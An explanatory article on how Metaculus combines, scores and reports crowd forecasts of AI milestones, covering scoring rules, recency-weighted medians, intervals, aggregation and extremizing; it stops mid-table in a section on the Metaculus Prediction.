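# Crowd forecasts of AI milestones: how they are combined, when they are scored and how accurate they have been

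## What is a crowd forecast of an AI milestone?

A crowd forecast combines many people's predictions into one. On an open forecasting platform, anyone can estimate how likely an event is, or when it will happen, and revise the estimate as news comes in. The platform publishes the combined forecast and scores the participants once the outcome is clear. Metaculus is one such platform, and according to its *FAQ*, it began with the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its main subjects.

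A long-running example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which concerns the first single system able to pass a fixed list of tests. In September 2025 its page carried these entries:

| Line on the page | Entry |
|---|---|
| Total forecasters | 1,675 |
| Median | 16 April 2027 |
| Lower 25% | 10 January 2026 |
| Upper 75% | 19 May 2030 |
| Probability before March 2020 | 0.1% |
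| Probability after 2200 | 2.2% |
| Opened | 18 January 2020 |
| Closes | 1 January 2200 |
| Scheduled resolution | 1 January 2200 |
| Spot scoring time | 20 January 2020 |

None of these entries is a score, because Metaculus scores forecasts only after the question resolves, meaning after it officially decides how the question turned out. Metaculus will then base the spot score on the forecast from 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,800 forecasters, a median of 3 September 2027, and an interval from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

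The dates in the table summarise a probability distribution. Someone answering a "when" question on Metaculus spreads 100% of probability over all the possible dates, putting more where they think the event is more likely. If the distribution is drawn as a curve, statisticians call its height at each date the probability density. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event happens between them. The total area to the left of a date is the probability that the event has happened by then, and the cumulative distribution gives this probability for every date.

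The median is the date at which this running total reaches 50%, so the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. The quartiles are the dates at which the total reaches 25% and 75%, and Metaculus shows the range between them beside the median. Metaculus combines users' current forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and calls the result the Community Prediction. In September 2025, the Community Prediction gave a 25% chance that the event would happen before 10 January 2026 and a 25% chance that it would happen after 19 May 2030.

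The interval holds only half of the probability, so even with good forecasts, about half of outcomes will fall outside it. People easily misread it as the range of plausible dates. The interval here is also lopsided, starting 15 months before the median and ending 37 months after it. The median doesn't show this, and it would stay the same even if everyone who expected the system after 2040 changed their guess to 2150.

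Metaculus asks people for probabilities on questions that events can settle, combines their answers, and keeps a record of who was right. A crowd forecast of this kind differs from a poll, which gathers opinions that may have no right answer, and from a prediction market, where people buy and sell shares and the price serves as the probability. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* draws a similar line between markets and its own crowd-forecasting site, where users also share their reasoning.

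### Kinds of question

The simplest kind of question is binary. It resolves Yes or No, and each forecaster gives one number, the probability of Yes. For example, 121 forecasters on Metaculus answered "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?", which resolved No. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

In a multiple-choice question, exactly one of several options will turn out true, and each forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) takes its options from scenarios by Aaronson, a computer scientist. One stored copy of the page, with 245 forecasters, showed "Futurama" at 29.9%, "AI-Dystopia" at 26.3% and "Singularia" at 18.3%, leaving about a quarter for the other two. A question group looks much the same on the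 screen, but it is a bundle of separate binary or other questions, such as whether something will happen by 2026, by 2027 and by 2028, and its probabilities need not add up to 100%.

On a numeric question, forecasters give a probability distribution over possible values. When 755 forecasters predicted the highest score that any system would achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, their median was 96.5, with an interval from 94.4 to 98.3. Date questions, such as the one on weakly general AI, work the same way, but the distribution is over dates. Both kinds can have open bounds, which let forecasters put some probability beyond the end of the range. The 2.2% after 2200 is an example, and it includes the possibility that nobody ever builds such a system.

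### From opening to resolution

Each Metaculus question has an open date, a close date and a resolution date. Forecasters can submit or change forecasts only between the open and close dates. The resolution date is when Metaculus expects to know the answer, but it is often a guess, and Metaculus does not treat it as binding. The question on Aaronson's scenarios opened on 22 January 2024, closes on 30 December 2049 and is expected to resolve on 1 January 2050.

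The question on weakly general AI stays open until 2200 unless a system meets its criteria first. If someone announced a qualifying system in 2028, Metaculus would close the question early and resolve it to the date on which the system met the criteria, even if the evidence took some months to become conclusive. If no system qualified by 2200, the question would resolve as later than its upper bound.

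Only Metaculus' administrators can resolve a question, and they follow its resolution criteria, not the background text. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a person or group in advance, called a "Resolution Council", to decide how the question resolves.

Some questions never get an answer. An Ambiguous resolution means that the facts remain too unclear. Metaculus resolved a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022 in this way, because it found no clear evidence that at least 100 had done so. Annulled means that the facts are clear enough but the question does not fit them, either because its wording left a case open or because one of its assumptions failed. A question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" foundered on the word, which researchers define in different ways. (Annulment became a separate option in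 April 2023; before then Metaculus resolved both sorts as Ambiguous.)

Metaculus scores neither. This matters more for AI than for elections, because a term like "general AI" is at least as hard to define as "ignition", and a question may stay open for decades before anyone learns whether it can be resolved as worded. If it can't, none of its forecasts are scored.

### Why a scoring rule must be proper

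A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die to show why simply awarding the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened does not work. Under that rule, someone who said 80% gets 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of rolling a six is one in six, or about 17%, and considers stating 5%, 17% or 30%. The average scores over the six faces are shown below, alongside those from two better rules.

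| Stated chance of a six | Obvious rule (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.153 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.139 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.157 |

Under the obvious rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 17% does better by stating 5%, and better still by stating 0%, which scores 0.83, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the other two rules, the forecaster does best by stating 17%. Such rules are called proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

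In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a scoring rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the general condition such a rule must meet.

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for someone who wants the best expected score on the question at hand, but people on a platform often want to beat one another instead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on questions she has also answered from her own account. This makes her look better by comparison and makes the crowd's forecast worse.

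### Brier score, log score and CRPS

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is No. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, as *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* points out, so a forecaster with no information does better to say 50%.

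The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. For the same 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 after a Yes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 after a No. Higher is better, and the best possible score on a binary question is 0. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the literature uses both sign conventions; many statisticians put a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. They also report that Good Judgment Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus with the log score.

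The Brier score and the log score treat confident mistakes differently. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 99% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it 99.9% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Their log scores are further apart, at −4.6 and −6.9. A failed forecast of 100% would get minus infinity under the log score, and Metaculus avoids this by keeping binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

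The probability of any exact instant is zero, so for date forecasts the log score uses the density, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at the date the event occurred. Metaculus adds a small constant to every curve so that no forecast can receive an infinite penalty when the event falls within the range. If the event falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a binary one.

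The other common choice for dates and quantities is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a date forecast, each day on the calendar gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by then and the truth (0 before the event, 1 from then on). The CRPS is the sum of these scores over all days. As a formula, it is the integral of (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² over all s, where F(s) is the cumulative probability at date s, t is the date of the event, and 1{s ≥ t} is 1 from the event onward and 0 before it.

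The CRPS is in units of time. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on the start of 2027 and half on the start of 2029, and the event happens at the start of 2028. For the two years between the forecast dates, the cumulative probability is 50% and the squared difference is 0.25, so the CRPS is half a year. A forecaster who put all the probability on the start of 2027 would have a CRPS of one year, which is the size of the error. Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for probability placed near the right date.

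*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) tests such rules in a simulation where the right ranking is known beforehand. Five simulated forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. One has the most information and uses it correctly. Another has the same information but always expects failure too soon. The CRPS and the log score both rank the correct forecaster first. The obvious rule from the die example, applied to dates, simply rewards the density at the outcome, and it ranks the forecaster who is always early first.

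Proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, though. In the same simulation, the CRPS ranks an unbiased forecaster with less information above one with more information who always expects failure too late, and the log score reverses that order. Waghmare and Ziegel say that no amount of data removes this kind of disagreement, so choosing a rule partly means deciding which errors matter.

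### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For date questions, about half of the outcomes should fall inside a calibrated forecaster's 50% intervals. One question is not enough to judge calibration, because an event given a 70% chance may well not happen.

Calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose 50 of 100 binary questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, no better than someone who knows nothing. Another forecaster says 90% on half of the questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% on the rest, of which 5 do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better score, 0.09, because of better discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that will not. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in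 *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, discuss the standard ways of splitting a Brier score into such parts and warn that they do not carry over easily to tournaments with mixed topics and time horizons.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found something close to the first case in its own predictions. It had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due. Those 743 were reasonably well calibrated, apart from overconfidence at 90% and above, but their Brier score was 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%.

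Poor discrimination may be the forecaster's fault, or the questions may be hard. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). An honest and skilled forecaster can reduce the first term to zero but cannot reduce the second, which is 0.25 for a toss-up, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. A Brier score of 0.2 would therefore be excellent on near toss-ups and very poor on near certainties, so comparing scores from different sets of questions can be misleading.

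One remedy is to compare the actual score with the score a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from the same probabilities. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* does this for Metaculus' Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* does it for a set of 64 binary AI questions and also simulates how much the score would vary by luck alone.

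## How do many forecasts become one median and an interval?

A crowd can receive a score only after someone has turned its many forecasts into one. On a binary question, Metaculus does this in four steps, which it lists in its FAQ:

1. Keep only each person's latest forecast.
2. Number these forecasts by age, from the oldest (1) to the newest (N).
3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
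4. Take the weighted median. To find it, sort the forecasts from the lowest probability to the highest, add up their weights in that order, and stop at the forecast where the running total reaches half of the whole.

Here are the steps for five forecasters, who happen to have grown more confident over time:

| Forecast | Number by age | Weight | Share of all weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
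| 20% | 1 | 2.72 | 9% | 9% |
| 30% | 2 | 4.11 | 14% | 23% |
| 40% | 3 | 5.65 | 19% | 43% |
| 70% | 4 | 7.39 | 25% | 68% |
| 80% | 5 | 9.36 | 32% | 100% |

The plain median is 40%, the middle of the five forecasts. The weighted median is 70%, because the running total of the weights passes one half there. If the same forecasts had arrived in the opposite order, with 80% the oldest and 20% the newest, the weighted median would be 30%.

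A forecaster can also change the weighted median by resubmitting the same forecast. If the person at 20% enters 20% again, that forecast becomes the newest, its share of the weight rises from 9% to 32%, and the weighted median drops from 70% to 40%. A jump this large requires a tiny crowd with a wide gap between the middle forecasts, but resubmitting a forecast also increases its weight in a large crowd.

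Extreme forecasts affect the median less than the mean. The weighted mean of the five forecasts is 57%, and it would rise to 63% if the newest forecaster said 99% instead of 80%. The weighted median would stay at 70%.

Multiple-choice questions need one more step because the medians for the options may not add up to 100%. If three equally weighted forecasters give three options 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each option is 30%. These medians total 90%, so each has to be scaled up to a third.

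Recency can matter on real questions too. MetaculR is a software package for analysing Metaculus data, and its *Advanced* documentation includes a question where the weighted median was 72% and the unweighted median was 78%, so the newer forecasts were lower than the older ones. Metaculus's data feed for programmers labels the Community Prediction "recency_weighted", according to christian's *Updates to Metaculus API*. Metaculus has also made its website's code public, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

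An example table in Metaculus' FAQ doesn't fit the four steps. With two forecasters, the newer forecast has 60% of the weight, so it should be the weighted median. The table instead shows the midpoint between the two forecasts, which is probably a simplification.

### How few people hold half the weight

In a large crowd, a small number of recent forecasts get most of the weight. The table applies the formula to some of the crowd sizes mentioned earlier.

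| Forecasters (N) | Newest forecasts that together hold half the weight | As a share of the crowd | √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | about 13 | 11% | 11 |
| 245 | about 20 | 8% | 16 |
| 755 | about 36 | 5% | 27 |
| 1,800 | about 57 | 3% | 42 |

The crowd size in the last row is roughly that of the weakly general AI question. In a crowd that size, the newest 57 forecasts count for as much as the other 1,743 put together. The oldest 900 share about three millionths of the weight, so changing their predicted dates to any others would have no visible effect if their weights stayed the same.

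The square root in the formula controls how fast the weight falls. Going back k places from the newest forecast lowers √n by about k/(2√N), as long as k is small compared with N. The weight therefore shrinks by a factor of about e^(−k/(2√N)), so it halves about every 1.4√N places, or every 59 places when N is 1,800. Without the square root, the newest forecast would hold about 63% of the weight however large the crowd, so the weighted median would always equal that forecast. With equal weights, it would take 900 of 1,800 forecasts to make up half the total weight.

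Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update to change the Community Prediction substantially. For 1,800 forecasters that is 42 people, who would hold 40% of the weight. That is enough to move the median a long way. Suppose all 42 react to news on a binary question by moving above everyone else. Half of the total weight must lie below the new median, and all of that half comes from the other forecasters, who hold 60%. The new median is therefore above five-sixths of the other forecasters' weight, well beyond the old upper quartile.

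This weighting makes the Community Prediction quick to respond to events, but also noisier than expected for the number of forecasters. With 1,800 forecasters, a mean with these weights has an effective sample size of about 160, meaning it is about as noisy as a plain mean of 160 independent forecasts. The people who update most recently may also differ from the rest. If a new AI model draws a few dozen enthusiasts to a question in one week, they can pull the forecast towards their view until others respond.

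Giving recent forecasts more weight seems to have been worthwhile on past questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an analysis of 899 Metaculus questions, this weighting improved the Brier score of the mean forecast from 0.138 to 0.122. Other formulas may do better, and a later section compares them.

### Dates and quantities

For date and numeric questions, Metaculus gives each forecaster a slider to shape their distribution as a bell curve. Forecasters can combine several curves if they think the outcome could fall in more than one part of the range.

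Metaculus then averages the distributions, using the same recency weights. For each date, it takes the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities that the event will have happened by then. These averages form the crowd's cumulative distribution, and Metaculus reads the median and quartiles off it.

The published median is calculated differently from the median of the forecasters' own medians, and the two can be years apart. For example, suppose two forecasters, given equal weight for simplicity, make predictions at the start of 2026. The first expects the event soon and spreads her probability evenly over the next two years, so her median is the start of 2027. The second has little idea when it will happen and spreads his evenly over the next 28 years, so his median is the start of 2040.

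| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | July 2026 | January 2027 | July 2027 |
| Second forecaster | January 2033 | January 2040 | January 2047 |
| Midpoint of the two | October 2029 | July 2033 | April 2037 |
| Average of the two distributions | December 2026 | November 2027 | January 2040 |

The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so the median of the two forecasters' medians is July 2033. The averaged distribution has its median in November 2027, more than five years earlier. The first forecaster puts all of her probability before 2028 and the second puts 7% of his there, so the average is 53.5%, just over half.

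Even when forecasters have equal weight, a confident one pulls the median towards her date more than an uncertain one does, because her probability is concentrated in a short period rather than spread over decades. If a few people on an AI question are nearly certain that a system will arrive within a year or two, and the rest have wide distributions, the published median can be much earlier than the date a typical forecaster would name.

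The interval changes even more. Averaging the two forecasters' quartiles gives a range from October 2029 to April 2037. The first forecaster gives that period no chance and the second gives it 27%, so on average they give it 13%. The range is far too narrow for a 50% interval, and it is in the wrong place. Averaging their distributions instead gives an interval from December 2026 to January 2040, which holds half of their combined probability.

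### What the interval means

On a date question, the interval shows the crowd's pooled uncertainty. If the crowd is well calibrated, the interval contains the outcome about half the time.

Pooled uncertainty combines each forecaster's own uncertainty with the disagreement among forecasters. The variance of the averaged distribution, a common measure of its spread, equals the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, with time in years, the first term is 32.8 and the second is 42.25, so disagreement accounts for a little over half of the total.

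The published median and quartiles don't show this split. On the weakly general AI question, the interval was 52 months wide in September 2025 and 37 months in the second half of 2026. It may have narrowed because people became surer of their own forecasts, because those with unusual views moved towards the others, or because the most recent forecasters to update were a more like-minded group.

On a binary question, the interval looks the same on the screen but shows how much the forecasters disagree. Each forecaster gives a single probability, so there are no distributions to average, and the quartiles come from sorting those probabilities. In the five-person example, the running total passes 25% at the forecast of 40% and passes 75% at the forecast of 80%, so the interval is 40% to 80%.

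For a yes-or-no question, the interval shows how much the forecasters disagree. It isn't a margin of error around the true probability. If 500 people all say 50%, the interval has no width, even though none of them thinks either outcome is more likely. It is very wide if half of them say 5% and half say 95%, although each person is then almost certain. The interval also can't be checked against the outcome, because the event either happens or doesn't.

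A narrow interval on a binary question can also result from forecasters copying each other. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones, but after that anyone can see it before answering. Ten people who each worked out 70% for themselves are better evidence than one person who did so and nine who copied the answer, but the interval is the same in both cases.

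### When opinion has two peaks

A median can mislead when forecasters fall into two camps. Suppose both forecasters in the date example are confident, and one spreads her probability evenly over 2026 and 2027 while the other spreads his evenly over 2039 and 2040. With equal weights, their combined cumulative distribution reaches 50% at the start of 2028 and stays there until the start of 2039. Any date in that gap counts as a median, although neither forecaster thinks the event could happen then.

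Metaculus' weights give the newer forecast 60% of the total. If the person who expects the earlier date forecasts last, the median is in August 2027. If the other person does, it is in May 2039. Their beliefs are the same in both cases, so the order of the forecasts alone moves the median by almost 12 years. Real crowds usually include some people with forecasts in between, which makes the jump smaller, but if there are few of them, a small shift in weight will still move the median a long way.

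*Metaculus and medians*, an essay on two questions about monkeypox, argues that a median can hide a long tail. On the number of infections in 2022, 203 users had made 817 predictions, and the site showed a Community Prediction of about 248,000. This was the median of a combined distribution that also gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. The essay estimates the mean of that distribution at 1.73 million, about seven times the median. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean about 2,316. The median alone would mislead someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines, because they also care about how large the disaster could be.

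In the discussion below the essay, the same writer gives an example about AI. Suppose a crowd believes there is a 40% chance that unaligned AI will kill everyone and a 60% chance that it will kill one person. The writer imagines this being reported as a prediction of 9,200 deaths, which would help nobody. The median of that distribution is actually one death, and 9,200 is close to the geometric mean. Reporting the true median would be even worse, because a headline of one death would leave out the 40% chance of extinction.

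The usual reply is that the mean has its own problems, especially for dates. A reader of the essay pointed to Metaculus' question on weakly general AI as a case where an expected value would be silly. In September 2025 the crowd put 2.2% of its probability after 2200, with no upper limit. Treating all of that 2.2% as the year 2200 would make the mean about four years later than treating it as 2027, and treating it as the year 3000 would make the mean 21 years later. The forecasts don't show how the probability is spread over the years after 2200, so the mean would depend on information the forecasters never gave. The essay's writer agreed that the median matters more than the mean for the arrival of AI, but still cared a lot about the tails.

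The essay also acknowledges that absurd answers, which a few people in any large group will give, can easily distort a mean. If some of them predict a hundred times as many infections as everyone else, the mean rises sharply while the median hardly moves. The mean is fragile even without such answers. The essay's own estimate of 1.73 million ignores the details of the distribution beyond the 95th percentile. Following the curve to the 99th percentile raises the estimate to 4.7 million, but most forecasters had probably given little thought to that part of the curve.

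For AI dates, the reply seems right about the mean, but it doesn't solve the median's problem with two camps. In the example with the gap, the mean falls in or near the middle of 2033, which is no better. The whole curve, or the probability of the event by each of a few dates, is more useful. "About half by the start of 2028, and nothing more until 2039" describes the two confident forecasters well, and it barely changes if one of them updates after the other. Metaculus displays the curve on the question page, but news reports and charts usually give only the median.

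The essay also quotes a friend who complained that on Metaculus "you can't size your bets." In a market, someone who knows a lot can bet a lot of money. On Metaculus, an expert and a casual visitor who forecast on the same day get almost the same weight. The expert can influence the median more by entering a narrower distribution, as the first example showed, but so can a visitor who is confident for no good reason.

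### Old forecasts, withdrawals and bots

Many people forecast once and never return, so their forecasts become stale and no longer reflect what is known or even what the forecasters now think. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus data, raised this as a weakness of the Community Prediction.

Besides weighting forecasts by recency, Metaculus lets people withdraw a forecast they no longer stand by, so that it stops counting towards the Community Prediction. In the five-person example, withdrawing the newest forecast, 80%, would lower the weighted median from 70% to 40%, while withdrawing the oldest would leave it at 70%.

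Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically once they have stood for a set share of the question's lifetime, which is 10% by default but which users can change. At the default setting, a neglected forecast is withdrawn after about five weeks on a question open for a year. On the question about Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds, open for almost 26 years, it takes about two years and seven months.

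The question on weakly general AI is scheduled to stay open from January 2020 to January 2200, so 10% of its lifetime is 18 years. Under the default setting, a forecast from the opening day would stand until January 2038. Someone who entered a date before ChatGPT existed and has not thought about it since still counts as a current forecaster. The FAQ gives no shorter limit for very long questions. In practice, automatic withdrawal does nothing to keep the crowd forecast up to date on this question or on other AI questions that close a century or more from now.

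Older forecasts lose influence mainly through the recency weights. The number of forecasters on the question rose from 1,675 in September 2025 to about 1,800 in the second half of 2026, so at least 125 or so of the forecasts were new. The newest 125 of 1,800 forecasts hold about 78% of the weight. Forecasts from before September 2025 therefore had at most a little over a fifth of the weight, and probably less, because some of the earlier forecasters will have updated theirs.

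This weighting keeps the median current only if people keep forecasting, because the weights depend on the order in which forecasts were made, not their age in days. If nobody updated a question for three years, the newest 57 forecasts would still hold half the weight, even though all of them would be at least three years old. The median for an obscure question may therefore be out of date, so it is worth checking the date of the latest activity before relying on it. *Kairosis* (2024) proposes a different weighted median, which favours forecasts made since opinion last appeared to shift.

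Forecasts of dates become outdated in a way that Yes-or-No forecasts don't, because some of the dates they consider possible pass without the event. Suppose 2026 ends without the event, and neither the confident nor the unsure forecaster from the first pair updates their forecast. A quarter of the crowd's probability is then on dates that have passed, and the lower quartile is still December 2026. When a question is still open, a lower quartile in the past is a sign that many of the forecasts need updating.

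If 2026 passes without the event, there are two ways to update the combined forecast, and they give very different medians. If both forecasters return, remove 2026 and spread their probability evenly over their remaining dates, the new median is in December 2027. If a reader instead removes 2026 from the old combined curve, the median is in the middle of 2033. The methods differ in how much weight they give the first forecaster, who had put half of her probability on 2026. When she updates on Metaculus, she gets a full share of the weight again. Removing 2026 from the combined curve cuts her share to about a third, because she gave that year a much higher probability than the other forecaster did. So on Metaculus, a crowd whose confident members keep pushing their dates back can keep publishing a median about a year away, and the only penalty for those members would be worse scores once the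 question resolved.

Metaculus leaves bots out of the Community Prediction by default. Bots are accounts run by programs, most of them built on large language models. Poor forecasting is no longer the reason for excluding them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that bots perform close to the level of the Community Prediction, though still behind Metaculus' professional forecasters.

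The weighting formula is still a good reason to keep bots separate, because it favors recent forecasts and a program can easily update every hour. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, 57 bots updating hourly would hold half the weight, and if they all ran on the same few language models, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Excluding bots keeps the Community Prediction a forecast by people, although it includes people who ask a chatbot for a date and enter the answer.

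## Would another way of combining forecasts be more accurate?

Metaculus could combine the same forecasts with a different average. Suppose five equally weighted forecasts put the chance of an event at 2%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median is 20% and the mean is 22.4%. Many people who study forecasting prefer a third average, the geometric mean of odds, which comes to 15.9%.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. To find the geometric mean of five odds, multiply them together and take the fifth root. Averaging their natural logarithms, called log-odds, leads to the same answer:

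| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | −3.892 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| 20% | 0.250 | −1.386 |
| 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 |
| Average | | −1.665 |

Log-odds of −1.665 correspond to odds of 0.189, or a probability of 15.9%.

Very low and very high forecasts affect the geometric mean of odds more than they affect the median or the mean. If the first person said 0.2% instead of 2%, the median would stay at 20% and the mean would fall to 22.0%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 10.6%. This larger drop is an improvement if she has inside information, but not if she typed a number without thinking.

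Uninformed forecasts near 50%, on the other hand, shift an average of log-odds less than they shift a mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that makes five separate attempts at each question. If four attempts give about 95% and the fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean drops by about 9 percentage points and the average of log-odds by only about 4.

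On date questions, the equivalent method multiplies the forecasters' curves together instead of adding them. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that this favours the outcomes forecasters agree on and is sensitive to probabilities near zero. In the earlier example, one forecaster spread her probability over two years and the other spread his over 28. Multiplying their curves rules out every date after 2027, because she gave those dates no chance, and the median becomes hers, January 2027. On a question about general AI, a few people who were certain of an early date could rule out all the later ones for the whole crowd. Metaculus averages the curves instead, so the combined forecast still shows the disagreement.

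### Do the differences matter?

These are Brier scores for the three averages on resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, covering all topics. Each average uses Metaculus' formula to give recent forecasts more weight.

| Average | 856 questions | Most recent 330 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.091 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best, but only slightly. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 85.9% or 14.1% would expect a score of 0.121, and one who always said 86.6% or 13.4% would expect 0.116. On the most recent questions, the geometric mean's lead over the median almost disappeared. The differences between the averaging methods are also smaller than the gain from recency weighting described earlier.

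*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments and also found that the median generally scored better than the mean.

Methods that differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular questions. In a simulation with ten forecasters, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differed by less than 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. When the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%, the gap could reach 18 points. Even a small gap can matter for rare disasters, because a 3% forecast means three times the risk of a 1% forecast.

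### Extremizing

Extremizing a combined forecast means making it more confident. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2022), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremization*, define it as an adjustment directly away from a reference value, usually 50%. The standard method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1. For the five forecasts above, a factor of 1.5 lowers the combined forecast from 15.9% to 7.6%, and a factor of 2.5 lowers it to 1.5%.

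The main argument for extremizing is that forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is Yes. Each now says 80%, so any average of their forecasts is also 80%. But someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds (4 × 4 = 16) and say 94%, so the correct extremizing factor here is 2. If both people had read the same article, 80% would already be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

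People may also misjudge the strength of their evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that if two forecasters with independent evidence both overstate their log-odds by a factor k, the right extremizing factor is 2/k. If k is 2, the plain geometric mean of odds is correct. If k is greater than 2, the combined forecast should be closer to 50% than that mean.

Forecasters in real crowds share only some of their evidence, so nobody can work out the right factor from the forecasts alone. In 2021, the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden looked for the factor that performs best when information is distributed among forecasters in the way that makes the combined forecast as bad as possible. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. For large crowds, the best factor approaches 1.73. They proved this for estimates of quantities,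 not for log-odds. Still, on 899 Metaculus questions, applying their method to log-odds improved the Brier score of the weighted geometric mean of odds from 0.116 to 0.111, which matched the score of the best fixed factor in hindsight, about 1.55.

Changing the reference value helped even more. Only 36% of those questions resolved Yes, and extremizing away from 36% instead of 50% lowered the score to 0.106. The choice of reference value can reverse the direction of the adjustment. With a factor of 1.5, a crowd forecast of 45% becomes 42.5% if the reference value is 50%, but 49.7% if it is 36%. However, the 36% was known only after the questions had resolved.

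The same objection applies to the extremizing factor. Some adjustment will always improve a set of past forecasts in hindsight unless they were perfectly calibrated, and the next set may need a different one. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. But in one of them, which had about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the researchers chose the factor after seeing the outcomes. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the log score from −0.370 to −0.386.

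Metaculus' crowd also became less underconfident over time. By the site's own measure, it was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards, so a factor fitted to the early years would have made later forecasts too extreme. A fairer test is to pick the factor that worked best on the last 100 questions and apply it to the next ones. Over roughly 200 questions, forecasts adjusted this way did about as well as the unadjusted ones.

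Some researchers now take more care to avoid hindsight. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, splits its questions into a training half and a test half. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses a factor of 1.5 taken from earlier work, without tuning it to its own 694,442 forecasts on 303 questions.

The case for extremizing is weaker on an open platform than the tournament results suggest. Forecasters on Metaculus can see the Community Prediction and read each other's comments, so they already share much of their information. Mild extremizing might still help, but the best evidence for this comes from years when the crowd was less well calibrated.

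### The Metaculus Prediction

For several years Metaculus published a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, beside the Community Prediction. A statistical model adjusted each user's forecasts for calibration and gave more weight to users with better track records. It also extremized the combined forecast, which means moving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. Metaculus wanted the result to be more accurate than the forecasts of the best individual user on the site.

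On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction, which comes from a model, was only slightly more accurate than the Community Prediction, which is a simple median. Their Brier scores were 0.107 and 0.108.

Others had claimed a much larger advantage. According to one published claim, the Metaculus Prediction outperformed the community median by 24% on binary questions and by 9% on numeric and date questions between 2015 and 2021. A reader recalculated the scores and could not find any such gap:

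| Binary questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community median |
|---|---|---|
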